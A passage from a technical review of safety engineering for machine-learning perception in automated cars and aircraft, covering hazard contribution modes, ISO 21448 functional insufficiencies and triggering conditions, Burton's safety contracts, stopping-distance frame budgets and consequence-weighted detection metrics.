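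Smith and colleagues also describe a pattern that joins the arguments for the four modes. They use it to infer that if each mode is acceptably managed, so is the component's whole contribution to the hazard. The four modes cover every hazardous output, because each output is either accurate or not and either expected or not. But Smith and colleagues say that neither the causes in the second line of argument nor their remedies are complete, and they offer the scheme as "a guide to thinking systematically about causes, effects, and hazard conditions". They add that a component's contribution often depends on its interactions with other components, but they leave those interactions out of scope. A finished set of arguments would therefore support only part of a system's safety case.

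### Three kinds of accurate and hazardous output

The accurate modes include outputs that need quite different remedies. For the +4 cm error, the engineers have set the accuracy band wider than the safety threshold. They can narrow the band and improve the component to match, or give the car better steering. With the old lane marking, the component correctly measures the wrong object, so a finer measurement would not help. The component has to learn which markings are valid, or the car has to get that information from another source, such as a map. Banking left is the best action under the aircraft's reward function, so the developers need to change the reward function or impose the rules of the air separately.

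Two of these cases can move to another mode if the reference changes. Suppose the old marking lies 60 cm outside the current lane edge. The error is zero if the reference is the distance to the marking the component found, but +60 cm if the reference is the distance to the current lane edge, and in that case the output has failed and is unsafe. Similarly, banking left would count as an error if the reward function penalized breaking the rules of the air. The +4 cm error is the same under any correct measurement of the lane edge, and the output counts as accurate only because the chosen band is 5 cm.

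A remedy listed for one kind of output can also suit another. Smith and colleagues list a valid safety threshold under outputs with error, but it is also the obvious remedy for the +4 cm case, which they would class as accurate. An engineer who followed only the advice for accurate outputs would add hazard precursors to the training data, when the problem is a tolerance 2 cm too wide. It is safer to identify which of the three situations applies before choosing a remedy.

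### Expectations and hindsight

"Expected" describes what the developers know, so the same output can change modes when they learn something. After a crash or near miss with a pedestrian in dark clothing, the developers may test the detector on similar images and find that it misses many of the pedestrians. The next miss would be expected, even if they had not yet changed the detector. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a model that has stopped learning always gives the same response to the same input, so the detector would have missed that person in that image from the day training ended, whether or not the developers expected it.

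How closely developers examine their test results also matters. Suppose a detector misses 100 of the 100,000 pedestrians in a validation set, or 0.1%. If 50 of the missed pedestrians are among the 500 people in dark clothing at night, the miss rate in that group is 10%. A team that looked only at the average would find a miss in that group surprising, but a team that had examined the group separately would not. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components (Research Summary)*, written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gupta (2020) says that engineers need a more refined definition of "normal" operating conditions to use the taxonomy correctly. Such a definition would help, but two teams could still disagree if they analysed the results in different detail.

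The same question applies to Smith and colleagues' own examples. They class the old lane markings as expected because hazard analysts could know about them, even though the component's developers had not put them in the training data. Safety engineers also know that people wear dark clothes at night. Either example could be classed as expected or unexpected, depending on whether the classification is based on what the safety analysts know or what the developers know.

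The distinction is still useful for choosing a remedy at a given time. Developers can cover a known weakness in the training data and tests, but an unknown one needs a monitor or backup that does not depend on anyone having foreseen it. The distinction is less useful for comparing incident records from different years or companies, because a fall in unexpected incidents could mean that the component had improved or only that its developers had anticipated more of its failures. Incident records would be easier to interpret if they stated who knew about the condition and when.

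### A simpler division and later uses

In 2017, Varshney and Alemzadeh proposed a simpler division of machine-learning outputs into desired and undesired, an idea Varshney had set out in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). They define safety in terms of risk, harm from unwanted outcomes, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. On this view, the +4 cm error, the old lane marking and the left turn are all undesired if they lead to harm, regardless of whether they were accurate.

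This avoids the disputes over references and expectations, but it gives the engineer less help in finding what to change, because "undesired" covers both a component that measures badly and one that measures the wrong object well. The four modes help mainly with diagnosis, since the practical advice is similar under both approaches. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend inherently safe design, safety margins, fail-safe mechanisms and procedural safeguards, which Smith and colleagues consider well aligned with most, if not all, of their own remedies.

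Few researchers seem to have taken up the scheme. In June 2026, Oak Ridge's record of the paper by Smith and colleagues showed two citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature. That count may miss some publications, and it doesn't measure how many engineers have used the modes. Smith and colleagues had planned to build templates for the modes into AdvoCATE, their software for writing safety cases.

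Pai later wrote an aviation paper with engineers from industry, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023). It divides the data that a component may meet in operation into categories and recommends analysing the component's effects in each. It lists hazard contribution modes among the effects to look for, but does not work through the four modes. Its "novelty" data are inputs that fall within the specified limits only because the specification lacks a relevant parameter, such as air temperature. Whether data count as novel depends on what the engineers know, much as unexpected performance does. If they had known how to detect these inputs, they would have added the parameter, and the inputs would no longer count as novel.

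In a 2025 paper, Pai derives a component's limits from the safety of the whole system, a step the 2020 scheme left out, though the paper's account of the method does not apply the modes. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment classes the loss of this warning as a minor failure condition, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Pai allocates part of this limit to missed signs, allows for two signs in an average four-hour flight, and sets the machine-learning component a target of 2 in 10,000 per flight.

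The aircraft taxis at up to 15.43 metres per second, and the component must be able to detect a sign from at most 85 metres. If the pilot takes three seconds to react, the aircraft travels about 46 metres before braking, then another 20 while braking at 6 metres per second squared. This leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. In that time, the component examines 12 images and confirms the sign if enough of them contain a detection.

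A single missed image is therefore not hazardous. If confirmation needed six detections and misses were independent, a detector that missed the sign in one image in ten would fail to confirm it about five times in 100,000. At two signs per flight, that is about one failure in 10,000 flights, which is within the target. But successive images of the same sign are usually similar, so misses tend to occur together and the true failure rate could be much higher. The safety threshold here applies to a series of outputs, whereas Smith and colleagues' diagram classifies each output individually as safe or unsafe.

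## Functional insufficiencies in ISO 21448

The car industry was working on the same problem before Smith and colleagues published their hazard contribution modes. In 2019, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued a provisional specification on hazards that arise in road vehicles without any fault. In June 2022, ISO replaced it with a full standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, means the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that works as its developers built it but may not be good enough for the road. An analyst using the hazard contribution modes starts from a component's output, while one using ISO 21448 looks for weaknesses in the specification or the technology and follows their effects through the car to a possible injury.

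### The boundary with ISO 26262

ISO 26262 covers only malfunctioning behaviour, such as the effects of a broken cable or a programming mistake. It assumes that a function is safe if it works as intended, which is a weak assumption for functions that depend on sensing their surroundings. ISO (2022) lists three ways such a function can be dangerous without having a fault: it cannot perceive the environment correctly, it copes badly with variations in sensor inputs or conditions, or its decisions differ from what people expect. All three are particularly relevant to machine learning.

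*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) uses potholes to illustrate the gap. Work under ISO 26262 begins with a description of the function. If that description does not require the car to slow down for bad road surfaces, a car that hits a pothole at full speed has not malfunctioned. The engineers will find no deviation to analyse and will not add a safety mechanism.

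ISO 21448 covers emergency intervention systems and every level of driving automation from driver assistance upwards. It leaves hardware and software faults to ISO 26262, cyberattacks to ISO/SAE 21434, and direct harm from the technology, such as eye damage from a laser scanner, to specialised standards. It also excludes older functions with well-established test methods, such as airbags. Weather comes under both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Water that gets into a camera housing can short-circuit the camera, which is a fault under ISO 26262, while water on the windscreen can blur the view of a working camera, which comes under ISO 21448.

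Sources differ on whether glare is a sensor fault. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) treats it as an outside condition that exposes an insufficiency. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists strong sunlight among sensor faults, along with water in the housing. That grouping may suit the paper's purpose of injecting degraded sensor data into tests, but a team that followed it would classify a pedestrian missed because of glare under ISO 26262 instead of ISO 21448.

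A hazard analysis also tends to find both kinds of cause. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) applied STPA, a method that examines how control of a system can become unsafe, and identified 103 causal scenarios. Of these, 55 were possibly connected with ISO 21448. Most of the rest involved faults in control units or communication networks, so they fell under ISO 26262.

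### Insufficiencies of specification and performance

A functional insufficiency is either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. ISO defines an insufficiency of specification as a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when certain conditions activate it. A performance insufficiency is a limitation of technical capability that contributes in the same way, such as a sensor's short range or a computer's lack of processing power. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the two more simply as incomplete requirements and technical limitations.

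Either kind can occur at the level of the whole vehicle or in one of its elements, such as a sensor, the detector or the planner:

- Specification, vehicle level: the specification for adaptive cruise control does not fully define the distance to the car in front, so the car follows too closely. This is one of ISO's own examples.
- Performance, vehicle level: an emergency-braking function cannot stop a fully loaded car within the distance that its specification requires.
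- Specification, element level: engineers specify a detection range of 50 metres for a detector that will work on roads where the car needs 80.
- Performance, element level: the detector has an adequate specification but misses too many obstacles.

The two element-level examples follow *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023), except for the distances. ISO's scope statement does not mention performance insufficiencies at vehicle level, but a note to the definition includes them. The difference has little practical effect, because a limitation of the whole car usually comes from one or more of its elements.

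The distinction between specification and performance insufficiencies matters because it determines the remedy. ISO gives the example of a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omitted it, in which case somebody has to write a requirement. If the specification had included the sign and the network still failed to recognise it, this would be a performance insufficiency, and somebody would have to improve the network.

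In Smith and colleagues' lane-keeping component, errors of +4 and +10 centimetres were unsafe even though they met the 20-centimetre requirement. Under ISO 21448, both would be insufficiencies of specification. The +25 centimetre error broke the requirement, so it would be a performance insufficiency if no hardware or software fault caused it. The classification is less clear when a detector's only requirement is "identify pedestrians". If it misses a man on a mobility scooter, engineers could classify the error as either type of insufficiency.

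### Changes between the 2021 draft and the 2022 edition

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft that ISO's members voted on in early 2021, used the term "performance limitation" for what the 2022 edition calls a performance insufficiency. The draft defined an insufficiency of specification as "leading to" hazardous behaviour, which the 2022 edition changed to "contributing to". The 2022 edition also describes an output insufficiency, the inadequate output of a single element, in its notes on the definition of functional insufficiency. Its table of causes has a new, separate row for insufficiencies of algorithms based on artificial intelligence.

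Both the draft and the later version include a note that functional insufficiencies lead to hazardous behaviour by definition. Until engineers have established the connection with a hazard, the insufficiency is only "potential". A detector that misses people in low sun would therefore have no functional insufficiency in this respect if the car used it only in an underground car park.

This makes the term narrower than "weakness" or "error rate", because whether a weakness counts depends on what the car does with the detector's output. The change to "contributing to" allows for weaknesses that are dangerous only in combination with others. The surviving note fits such weaknesses less well, because its "lead to" could suggest that each insufficiency must be enough on its own.

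### A camera and the low sun

The chain of cause and effect in ISO 21448 is easiest to follow through a single case. The imaginary car from the earlier examples is heading west at 50 km/h, an hour before sunset. It has a camera and a pedestrian detector but no radar. A woman steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead, directly below the sun.

1. The triggering condition is the specific condition of the scenario that sets the chain going. Here it is the low sun ahead, with the woman in the brightest part of the image. Czarnecki and Kuwajima count the missed object itself as part of the triggering condition.
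2. The triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency. The camera and detector cannot pick out a person against such a bright background. This performance insufficiency also exists at noon, much like a dormant fault, but has no effect then.
3. An output insufficiency results, because the detector reports no box for her.
4. The car shows hazardous behaviour by keeping its speed when it should brake.
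5. This behaviour creates a hazard, the potential for hitting someone. It becomes a hazardous event because the scenario includes a person in the lane.
6. Harm follows if nobody gains control of the event in time. The woman could still jump back, or a driver could brake.

If the insufficiency belongs to the vehicle as a whole, there is no output insufficiency, and the triggering condition leads directly to hazardous behaviour.

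ISO separates hazardous behaviour from the hazard that it causes, although safety engineers often use "hazard" for both. It treats the hazard as the source of the harm, while a person's presence and the failure to control the event only contribute to it. Where an analyst draws the line between hazard and harm affects what counts as controlling the event. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) gives an example in which sheets of ice lie on the roof of a truck, and the automated car behind does not increase its distance because it can barely observe the truck's load. The paper treats the unadjusted distance as the hazard. Some of ISO's examples count collisions as hazards, but the paper does not, so that emergency braking up to the moment of impact can still count as controlling the event. In a separate chain of events in the same example, the ice falls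 and the car makes an inadequate evasive manoeuvre because engineers specified it badly.

Glare is a realistic trigger, though tests do not always isolate it. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a simulated car's perception failed completely with the sun directly ahead. The failure cannot be attributed to glare alone, because the simulation also included a deliberately altered stop sign and dusk-like light, with the sun's altitude set at −10 degrees, nominally below the horizon. *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025) planned tests for a fixed camera that watches the area behind a reversing truck, with the sun at 6 degrees in simulation and 9 degrees in a scale model. It notes that glare is often worst when the light comes from just outside the camera's field of view, an effect that tests varying only the sun's height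 would miss.

### Duration and the role of each condition

The chain includes no minimum duration for an output insufficiency. Suppose the car needs half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h, which leaves 17 metres, or about 24 frames, to detect the woman. The car can still stop in time if the glare hides her in only the first ten frames, but not if it hides her in all 24.

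This is Czarnecki and Kuwajima's main criticism of the cause-and-effect model. They add hazardous error sequences to the model, which are series of errors over time that cause hazardous behaviour. A hazardous error pattern describes a whole class of such sequences, for example by how long in total the detector misses an obstacle as the car approaches it. The car's behaviour also has to be judged over time, because harder braking later can make up for a brief interruption in braking.

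They also sort the conditions of a scenario by whether they affect the system's inputs and whether they affect the chance that hazardous behaviour leads to harm. The angle of the sun affects what the camera sees. A slippery road makes a collision more likely without changing the image. The woman's presence affects both the image and the chance of harm. An analyst judging only how severe a missed braking action could be can therefore leave out the sun and use a simpler simulation, but has to include the sun to find out why the car did not brake.

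### Single-point and multiple-point insufficiencies

In a camera-only system, the detector's weakness in low sun is a single-point functional insufficiency because, once activated, it leads directly to hazardous behaviour. A multiple-point functional insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour only together with insufficiencies of other elements. Adding a radar can change the detector's weakness from single-point to multiple-point, depending on how the fusion stage combines the two sensors.

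Suppose the car brakes when either sensor reports a person. The dazzled camera is then dangerous only if the radar also misses the woman, perhaps because it cannot separate her weak reflection from that of a parked van. The low sun activates the camera's insufficiency, and the van activates the radar's. If the engineers instead require both sensors to agree, to prevent needless braking, the radar cannot make up for the camera, so the camera's insufficiency is single-point even though the car has two sensors.

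The table shows that each design has the opposite effect on false detections, which can make the car brake hard in front of other traffic.

| Design | The camera misses a real person | The camera reports a person who is not there |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | Single-point | Single-point |
| Car brakes if either sensor reports a person | Multiple-point | Single-point |
| Car brakes only if both sensors report a person | Single-point | Multiple-point |

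The label for a weakness therefore depends on the architecture and the hazard. It can also affect how much testing a manufacturer has to do. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (Balu, Geissler and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage from the standard that allows lower validation targets for multiple-point insufficiencies, subject to considerations of independence. To use lower targets, the manufacturer needs evidence that the camera and radar do not tend to miss the same people.

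ISO 21448's definition of a multiple-point insufficiency mentions only the insufficiencies of other elements. If the sun dazzles the camera while a broken connector has disabled the radar, the broken connector is a fault under ISO 26262. Read literally, the definition does not cover this combination, so a manufacturer needs someone to check cases that involve both standards.

### The four scenario areas

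ISO 21448 also sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. This produces four areas, shown here with examples for the car with a camera alone:

- Area 1, known and not hazardous: a pedestrian crosses at noon in clear weather, and the team has confirmed that the car stops.
- Area 2, known and hazardous: a pedestrian crosses below a low sun, and the team has seen the detector miss people in this situation.
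- Area 3, unknown and hazardous: the sun is behind the car but reflects off a glass building into the camera, and nobody has thought of testing this.
- Area 4, unknown and not hazardous: evening light flickers through a row of trees, which nobody has tested but the detector can handle.

As *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains, the aim is to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. Testing can move the glass building scenario from area 3 (unknown, hazardous) to area 2 (known, hazardous), but this doesn't make the car safer. The developers then have to change the system, for example by adding a radar, restricting the function when the camera detects glare, or handing control to the driver. If the change works, the scenario moves to area 1 (known, not hazardous).

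According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, engineers following the standard first identify the hazards and set criteria for acceptable risk, then look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions and estimate how likely they are to cause harm. The engineers evaluate known scenarios, explore for unknown ones, and continue to watch for problems after release. Some hazardous scenarios may remain if the residual risk meets the criteria, which can be based on traffic statistics, such as one accident per given number of kilometres.

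*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses a simple test to sort simulated scenarios. Let g(t) be a measure of safety at time t that falls below zero when the system violates a safety constraint. A scenario that lasts until time T counts as a triggering condition if

g(t) < 0 for some t between 0 and T

Otherwise, the scenario goes into area 1 as known to be safe. This is convenient for automatic testing but looser than ISO's definition, in which the triggering condition is a specific condition within the scenario. A failed run would show that the car hit the woman, but not that the sun was the cause. The method also represents the scene with symbolic coordinates, not realistic images, so it is better at finding dangerous positions and movements than at finding glare.

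The division between known and unknown scenarios has the same weakness as Smith and colleagues' division between expected and unexpected performance, because both change when the developers learn something. In the other half of each classification, Smith and colleagues divide hazardous outputs by accuracy, while ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether the vehicle's behaviour is hazardous. A scenario can therefore stay in area 1 even if the detector makes many errors, as long as the rest of the car keeps those errors from causing hazardous behaviour.

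### Objections to a separate standard

ISO accepts that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, which come from mistakes in design or development. It treats them separately because they require different measures, and because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and so addresses only deviations from it.

Werling and colleagues disagree with the separation, at least for highly automated cars. Their paper describes the safety framework for BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver having to watch the road. They found that the overlap between the standards caused redundant work and could leave gaps in responsibility at the boundary between them. Keeping the two sets of activities and documents consistent also took extra effort.

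Werling and colleagues also object that ISO 26262 expects developers to resolve every error they identify. No current perception system can meet a requirement like the imaginary detector's every time, so intensive enough testing will find violations. ISO 21448 allows for such limitations, but Werling and colleagues could not work out how to validate ISO 26262's safety concepts when the sensors are noisy.

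ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 arguably work well together when a driver is supervising. For a lane-keeping system, engineers can limit the steering force so that the driver can always correct a sharp turn by the system. The limiter needs no camera and fits within ISO 26262. The driver can usually correct it when the car drifts more gently, so the manufacturer can use road tests to show that such drifts are rare enough, for example one per 1,000 hours. This satisfies ISO 21448 without a detailed target for every component. At Level 3 and above, the driver is not available as an immediate backup, so the detector, radar and planner must all meet demanding targets.

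ISO 21448 suggests that manufacturers derive these targets from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle, but Werling and colleagues find it vague about how. Suppose a car may fail to brake for at most one in 100,000 people who step into its lane. Engineers have to divide this allowance among missed detections, wrong predictions and hardware faults, and account for cases where the radar compensates for the camera. A calculation that included only insufficiencies would underestimate the risk, because the consequences for the pedestrian are the same whether a broken cable or low sun caused the miss. Werling and colleagues add that ISO/PAS 8800, the later guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, takes the component targets as given.

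Czarnecki and Kuwajima offer one way to derive them. They start with a hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, such as an interruption in braking, and work backwards through a model of the system to the broadest set of component errors that would produce it. For the woman in the low sun, this means missing her in every one of the first 24 frames. Engineers can then set an upper limit on how often that pattern may occur. The result depends on how well the model represents the car and the road, and they demonstrate the method only on an automated speed-control function.

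Werling and colleagues are promoting their own framework, and their experience comes from one product with a narrow range of uses. They still agree with ISO that faults and performance problems need different measures. They argue that much of the development work is the same for both, and ISO's reasons do not rule this out. A manufacturer can keep the two categories for choosing remedies and still calculate their combined risk, as it must for cars that drive without supervision.

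ISO has begun to revise the standard, but the 2022 edition remains current. ISO marked it for revision on 14 October 2025, and the draft second edition reached a new stage on 3 July 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The project's published scope keeps the 2022 wording, including the exclusion of faults covered by ISO 26262. DIN's *Road vehicles*, the German standards body's page for the project, lists the responsible working group as "Functional safety".

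## Wrong outputs that reach the system's behaviour

In ISO 21448's chain of events, a wrong output becomes dangerous only when the vehicle acts on it, and most wrong outputs have little effect on the vehicle. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) calculated how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each perception error in two driving datasets. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. An error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to risk, although the percentages depend on the thresholds.

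### Five kinds of detector error

A pedestrian detector's list of boxes can be wrong in five ways, each with a typical effect on the planner:

- Missed: the detector reports no box for a woman in the lane, so the planner treats the lane as clear and keeps the car's speed.
- Invented: it reports a box where there is nobody, and the planner brakes or swerves.
- Misplaced: a box too far ahead makes the planner brake late, and a box too far to the side can put a woman who is in the lane on the pavement. A box that is too near only makes the car brake early.
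- Misclassified: it labels a crouching child as a traffic cone. The planner steers around the cone but makes no allowance for it running into the road.
- Duplicated: it reports two boxes, half a metre apart, for one person. If the tracker pairs the person's path with each box in turn, ten times a second, someone standing still appears to move at 5 metres per second, and the planner may brake.

*A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) gives examples from simulated drives with a laser-based detector. The car hit a vehicle in one example and a pedestrian in another after the detector missed them. In a third, the detector reported a nonexistent object with one corner in the car's lane, and the car stopped. None of this happened when the planner received the objects' true positions, so the detector's errors were the cause.

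In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) judge that a driver might regain control after a false obstacle causes a wrong manoeuvre. They give a worse rating to outputs that arrive too late for the car to brake, because the driver could not take over in time.

Wrong outputs other than boxes can also change what a car does. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, describe a hands-off driving function that works only on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the function can switch on when the driver still needs to steer. Their ISO 26262 analysis put no special safety requirements on this function because the driver remains responsible, but their ISO 21448 analysis found a hazard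 that could cause severe injuries.

### Burton's causal model

Burton distinguishes the output of the trained model, M_M, from the output of the machine-learning system, M_S, although the word "output" is often used for both. A post-processing step checks or corrects the model's output, for example by suppressing results for unfamiliar inputs, repeating the calculation in another way or rejecting implausible values. The result is the system's output, and only this reaches the planner.

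Burton defines a safety-related failure as a wrong output of M_M that can lead to an unsafe action of M_S because post-processing does not compensate for it well enough. As in ISO 21448, a triggering condition exposes an insufficiency of the model, which he traces to causes such as gaps in the training data or an unsuitable network design. The same missing box can therefore be a safety-related failure in one car but not in another that has the same detector and better post-processing.

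The definition requires a wrong output, so it leaves out Smith and colleagues' cases of accurate but hazardous outputs, such as the correct measurement of an old lane marking.

An analyst can also use the model to ask which errors post-processing can catch. Burton expects post-processing to handle frequent errors scattered over many inputs better than several in a row, and invented objects better than missed ones. In his example analysis of a pedestrian detector, plausibility checks can remove some invented people, while finding missed people requires comparing the output with other sensor data. For two causes of misclassification, he lists only remedies during development, such as more balanced training data.

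### The safety contract and its probability

Burton's safety contract is the partial specification introduced earlier, in which every input that meets the assumptions A must yield an output that meets the guarantees G. It applies to the output after post-processing, M_S. If the assumptions limit the contract to pedestrians within 50 metres, a miss at 60 metres does not break it. A single miss at 40 metres does, if the guarantee forbids all misses. No perception network could pass such a test, so Burton replaces "every input" with a minimum probability. Let P(i) be the probability that input i occurs in operation. The system is acceptably safe if

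[sum of P(i) over inputs that meet both A and G] ÷ [sum of P(i) over inputs that meet A] ≥ AC

where AC is the acceptance criterion, such as 0.997. The fraction is the probability that the system keeps its guarantees, given that the assumptions hold.

Nobody knows P(i) for a public road, so engineers count the test inputs that meet the assumptions and find the share that break the guarantees. This share is the measured failure rate, λ, and 1 − λ must exceed AC. The count treats all test inputs as equally likely, which can understate the failure rate on the road. Suppose a team tests 10,000 encounters with pedestrians. The system fails in 9 of the 9,000 daytime encounters and 11 of the 1,000 at night, so λ is 0.2% and the system passes. If 40% of real encounters happen at night, the failure rate on the road is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 1.1%, or 0.5%, and the system should not have passed.

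Confirming a low failure rate also takes a lot of testing. Even if no failures occur, a team needs about 30,000 independent encounters to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Kaindl and Kramer would therefore add a theoretical upper bound on the model's error to the measured rate in their hazard calculation. When they wrote in 2020, the available bounds for deep networks were still orders of magnitude away from measured errors.

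Burton therefore combines several kinds of evidence. For each class of error, engineers set a target for the model and a minimum diagnostic coverage, which is the share of errors that checks detect during operation. If a model fails in 2% of encounters and the checks catch 95% of those failures, undetected failures remain in 0.1% of encounters. The coverage has to hold for the errors that matter, because checks that catch 95% of brief misses may catch a much smaller share of long ones.

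### How many frames a car can lose

Burton's example of an acceptance criterion requires a detector to find each pedestrian within the critical range at least once in any sequence of N images, accurately enough to avoid a collision. He leaves N open because it depends on the application. For a given car, N follows from the stopping distance.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. It begins to brake 0.5 seconds after a detection and then slows by 7 metres per second squared. With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the stopping distance is

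v × t + v² ÷ 2a = 6.9 + 13.8 = 20.7 metres

If a pedestrian standing in the lane first becomes visible at 30 metres, the car has 9.3 metres to spare, which it covers in 0.67 seconds. At ten frames a second, the detector can miss the pedestrian in the first six frames and the car will still stop in time, provided the first frame is captured just as the pedestrian comes into view. N is therefore seven. After seven misses the car hits the pedestrian at about 9 km/h, and after ten at about 29 km/h.

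The limit changes quickly with speed, even though the detector stays the same:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Time to spare from 30 metres | Missed frames the car can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9.1 m | 2.50 s | 25 |
| 40 km/h | 14.4 m | 1.41 s | 14 |
| 50 km/h | 20.7 m | 0.67 s | 6 |
| 60 km/h | 28.2 m | 0.11 s | 1 |

On a wet road where the car can decelerate at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h. Even a perfect detector could not prevent the collision, so the car has to drive more slowly where its view is this short.

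An ordinary miss rate does not depend on the order of the misses. Seven misses spread over 100 frames and seven in a row both give a rate of 7%, but in this example only the run of seven, straight after the pedestrian appears, causes a collision. If each frame had an independent one-in-ten chance of a miss, a run of seven at that moment would happen once in ten million encounters on average. Real misses tend to cluster, as with the taxiway signs, so developers have to measure runs directly.

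### Scores weighted by consequence

The usual score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP), which combines the share of real objects the detector finds with the share of its boxes that are right, averaged over confidence settings and kinds of object. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), named after a widely used driving dataset, gives half its weight to mAP and half to the accuracy of properties such as the matched boxes' position, size and direction. Neither score depends much on whether a missed car was braking just ahead or parked far down a side street. Researchers have tried three main ways to make scores reflect this difference.

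One is to calculate the physical effort that each error demands. For a stationary object at distance R, a car must brake at

v² ÷ 2(R − v × t)

In the stopping example, the required braking is 4.2 metres per second squared when the pedestrian appears, 6.6 after six missed frames and 7.2 after seven, which is slightly more than the car can achieve. Kaul and colleagues score a missed object by the highest braking demand during the miss. For an invented object, they multiply the average braking demand by the duration. In one recording, a tracker kept a phantom object ahead of the car for 19 seconds. No single frame required braking harder than 1.6 metres per second squared, but the total braking demand amounted to a needless speed reduction of 26 km/h. Scoring only the worst frame would have made this error look minor.

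Another approach weights each object by its position and movement. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object three values between 0 and 1, for how close it is, how close it will pass if nothing changes its course, and how soon. They combine them as

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_distance) × (1 − κ_passing) × (1 − κ_time)

A missed object lowers the detector's score in proportion to its weight, κ. The values for current distance, passing distance and time until passing each fall to zero at a limit the user chooses. With limits of 20 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds respectively, a car 16 metres away that will pass at 12 metres in four seconds has a weight of 0.94. A car on a direct collision course has a weight of 1, and a car 16 metres away and leaving has a weight of 0.36. With these limits, the weight separates approaching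 cars from departing ones much better than it separates dangerous cars from harmless ones.

The third approach is planner-centric, meaning that it measures how an error changes the car's plan. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural planner on recorded drives to estimate where a car will be over the next four seconds. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. The score, PKL, adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

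PKL = sum over future times of D(plan from true objects ‖ plan from detected objects)

A perfect detector has a PKL score of 0, and a phantom box behind the car that leaves the plan unchanged adds nothing. Suppose, for simplicity, that the car can only continue or stop. If the true scene gives a 90% probability of continuing and a phantom box reduces this to 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76. A missed pedestrian that changes the probability of stopping from 90% to 10% also scores 1.76. Here a needless stop and a possible death get the same score because PKL measures the change in the plan.

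To test PKL against human judgement, Philion and colleagues chose 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS differed on which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, online workers chose the set that PKL ranked as more dangerous. Comments from some workers suggest that they had not understood the task, and workers' opinions cannot replace collision data.

### Changes in the ranking of detectors

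Ceccarelli and Montecchi ranked nine detectors by how well they found cars in nuScenes, using 1,500 combinations of limits. When a box had to be within half a metre of the true position, the ranking differed from the average-precision ranking in 567 combinations. With a tolerance of four metres, it differed in 1,425. Seven of the nine detectors were variants of one design with nearly equal scores, so small differences could reorder them. At half a metre, the two weak camera-only detectors stayed at the bottom in every combination. The detector with the highest average precision lost first place in some combinations, but by margins so small that retraining the networks might reverse them.

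Larger reversals appear in more recent results. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use a score that penalises boxes that leave part of an object uncovered or place it too far away. If a truck is 30 metres ahead, a box at 32 metres loses points for distance, but a box at 28 metres does not. They average this score with NDS to get NDS-USC. Two camera-based detectors, PETR and PGD, swapped ranks under NDS-USC after the same additional training.

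They also tested detectors at a road junction where cars could receive data from roadside sensors. A system that combined the car's laser scanner with roadside scanners had a higher mean average precision (mAP), measured from the car's viewpoint, than one that used only the car's own scanner and camera. When a match depended mainly on how well a detection covered the near side of the object, the car-only system scored much higher. The roadside data helped the combined system find objects, but that system tended to place them slightly too far from the car.

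| Detectors compared | Standard score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Two laser-based detectors (Ceccarelli and Montecchi) | 0.722 and 0.717 | 0.7895 and 0.7903 |
| PETR and PGD (Liao and colleagues) | 52.40 and 48.87 | 64.68 and 65.28 |
| Car and roadside scanners; car's own scanner and camera (Liao and colleagues) | 67.49 and 61.92 | 55.76 and 60.94 |

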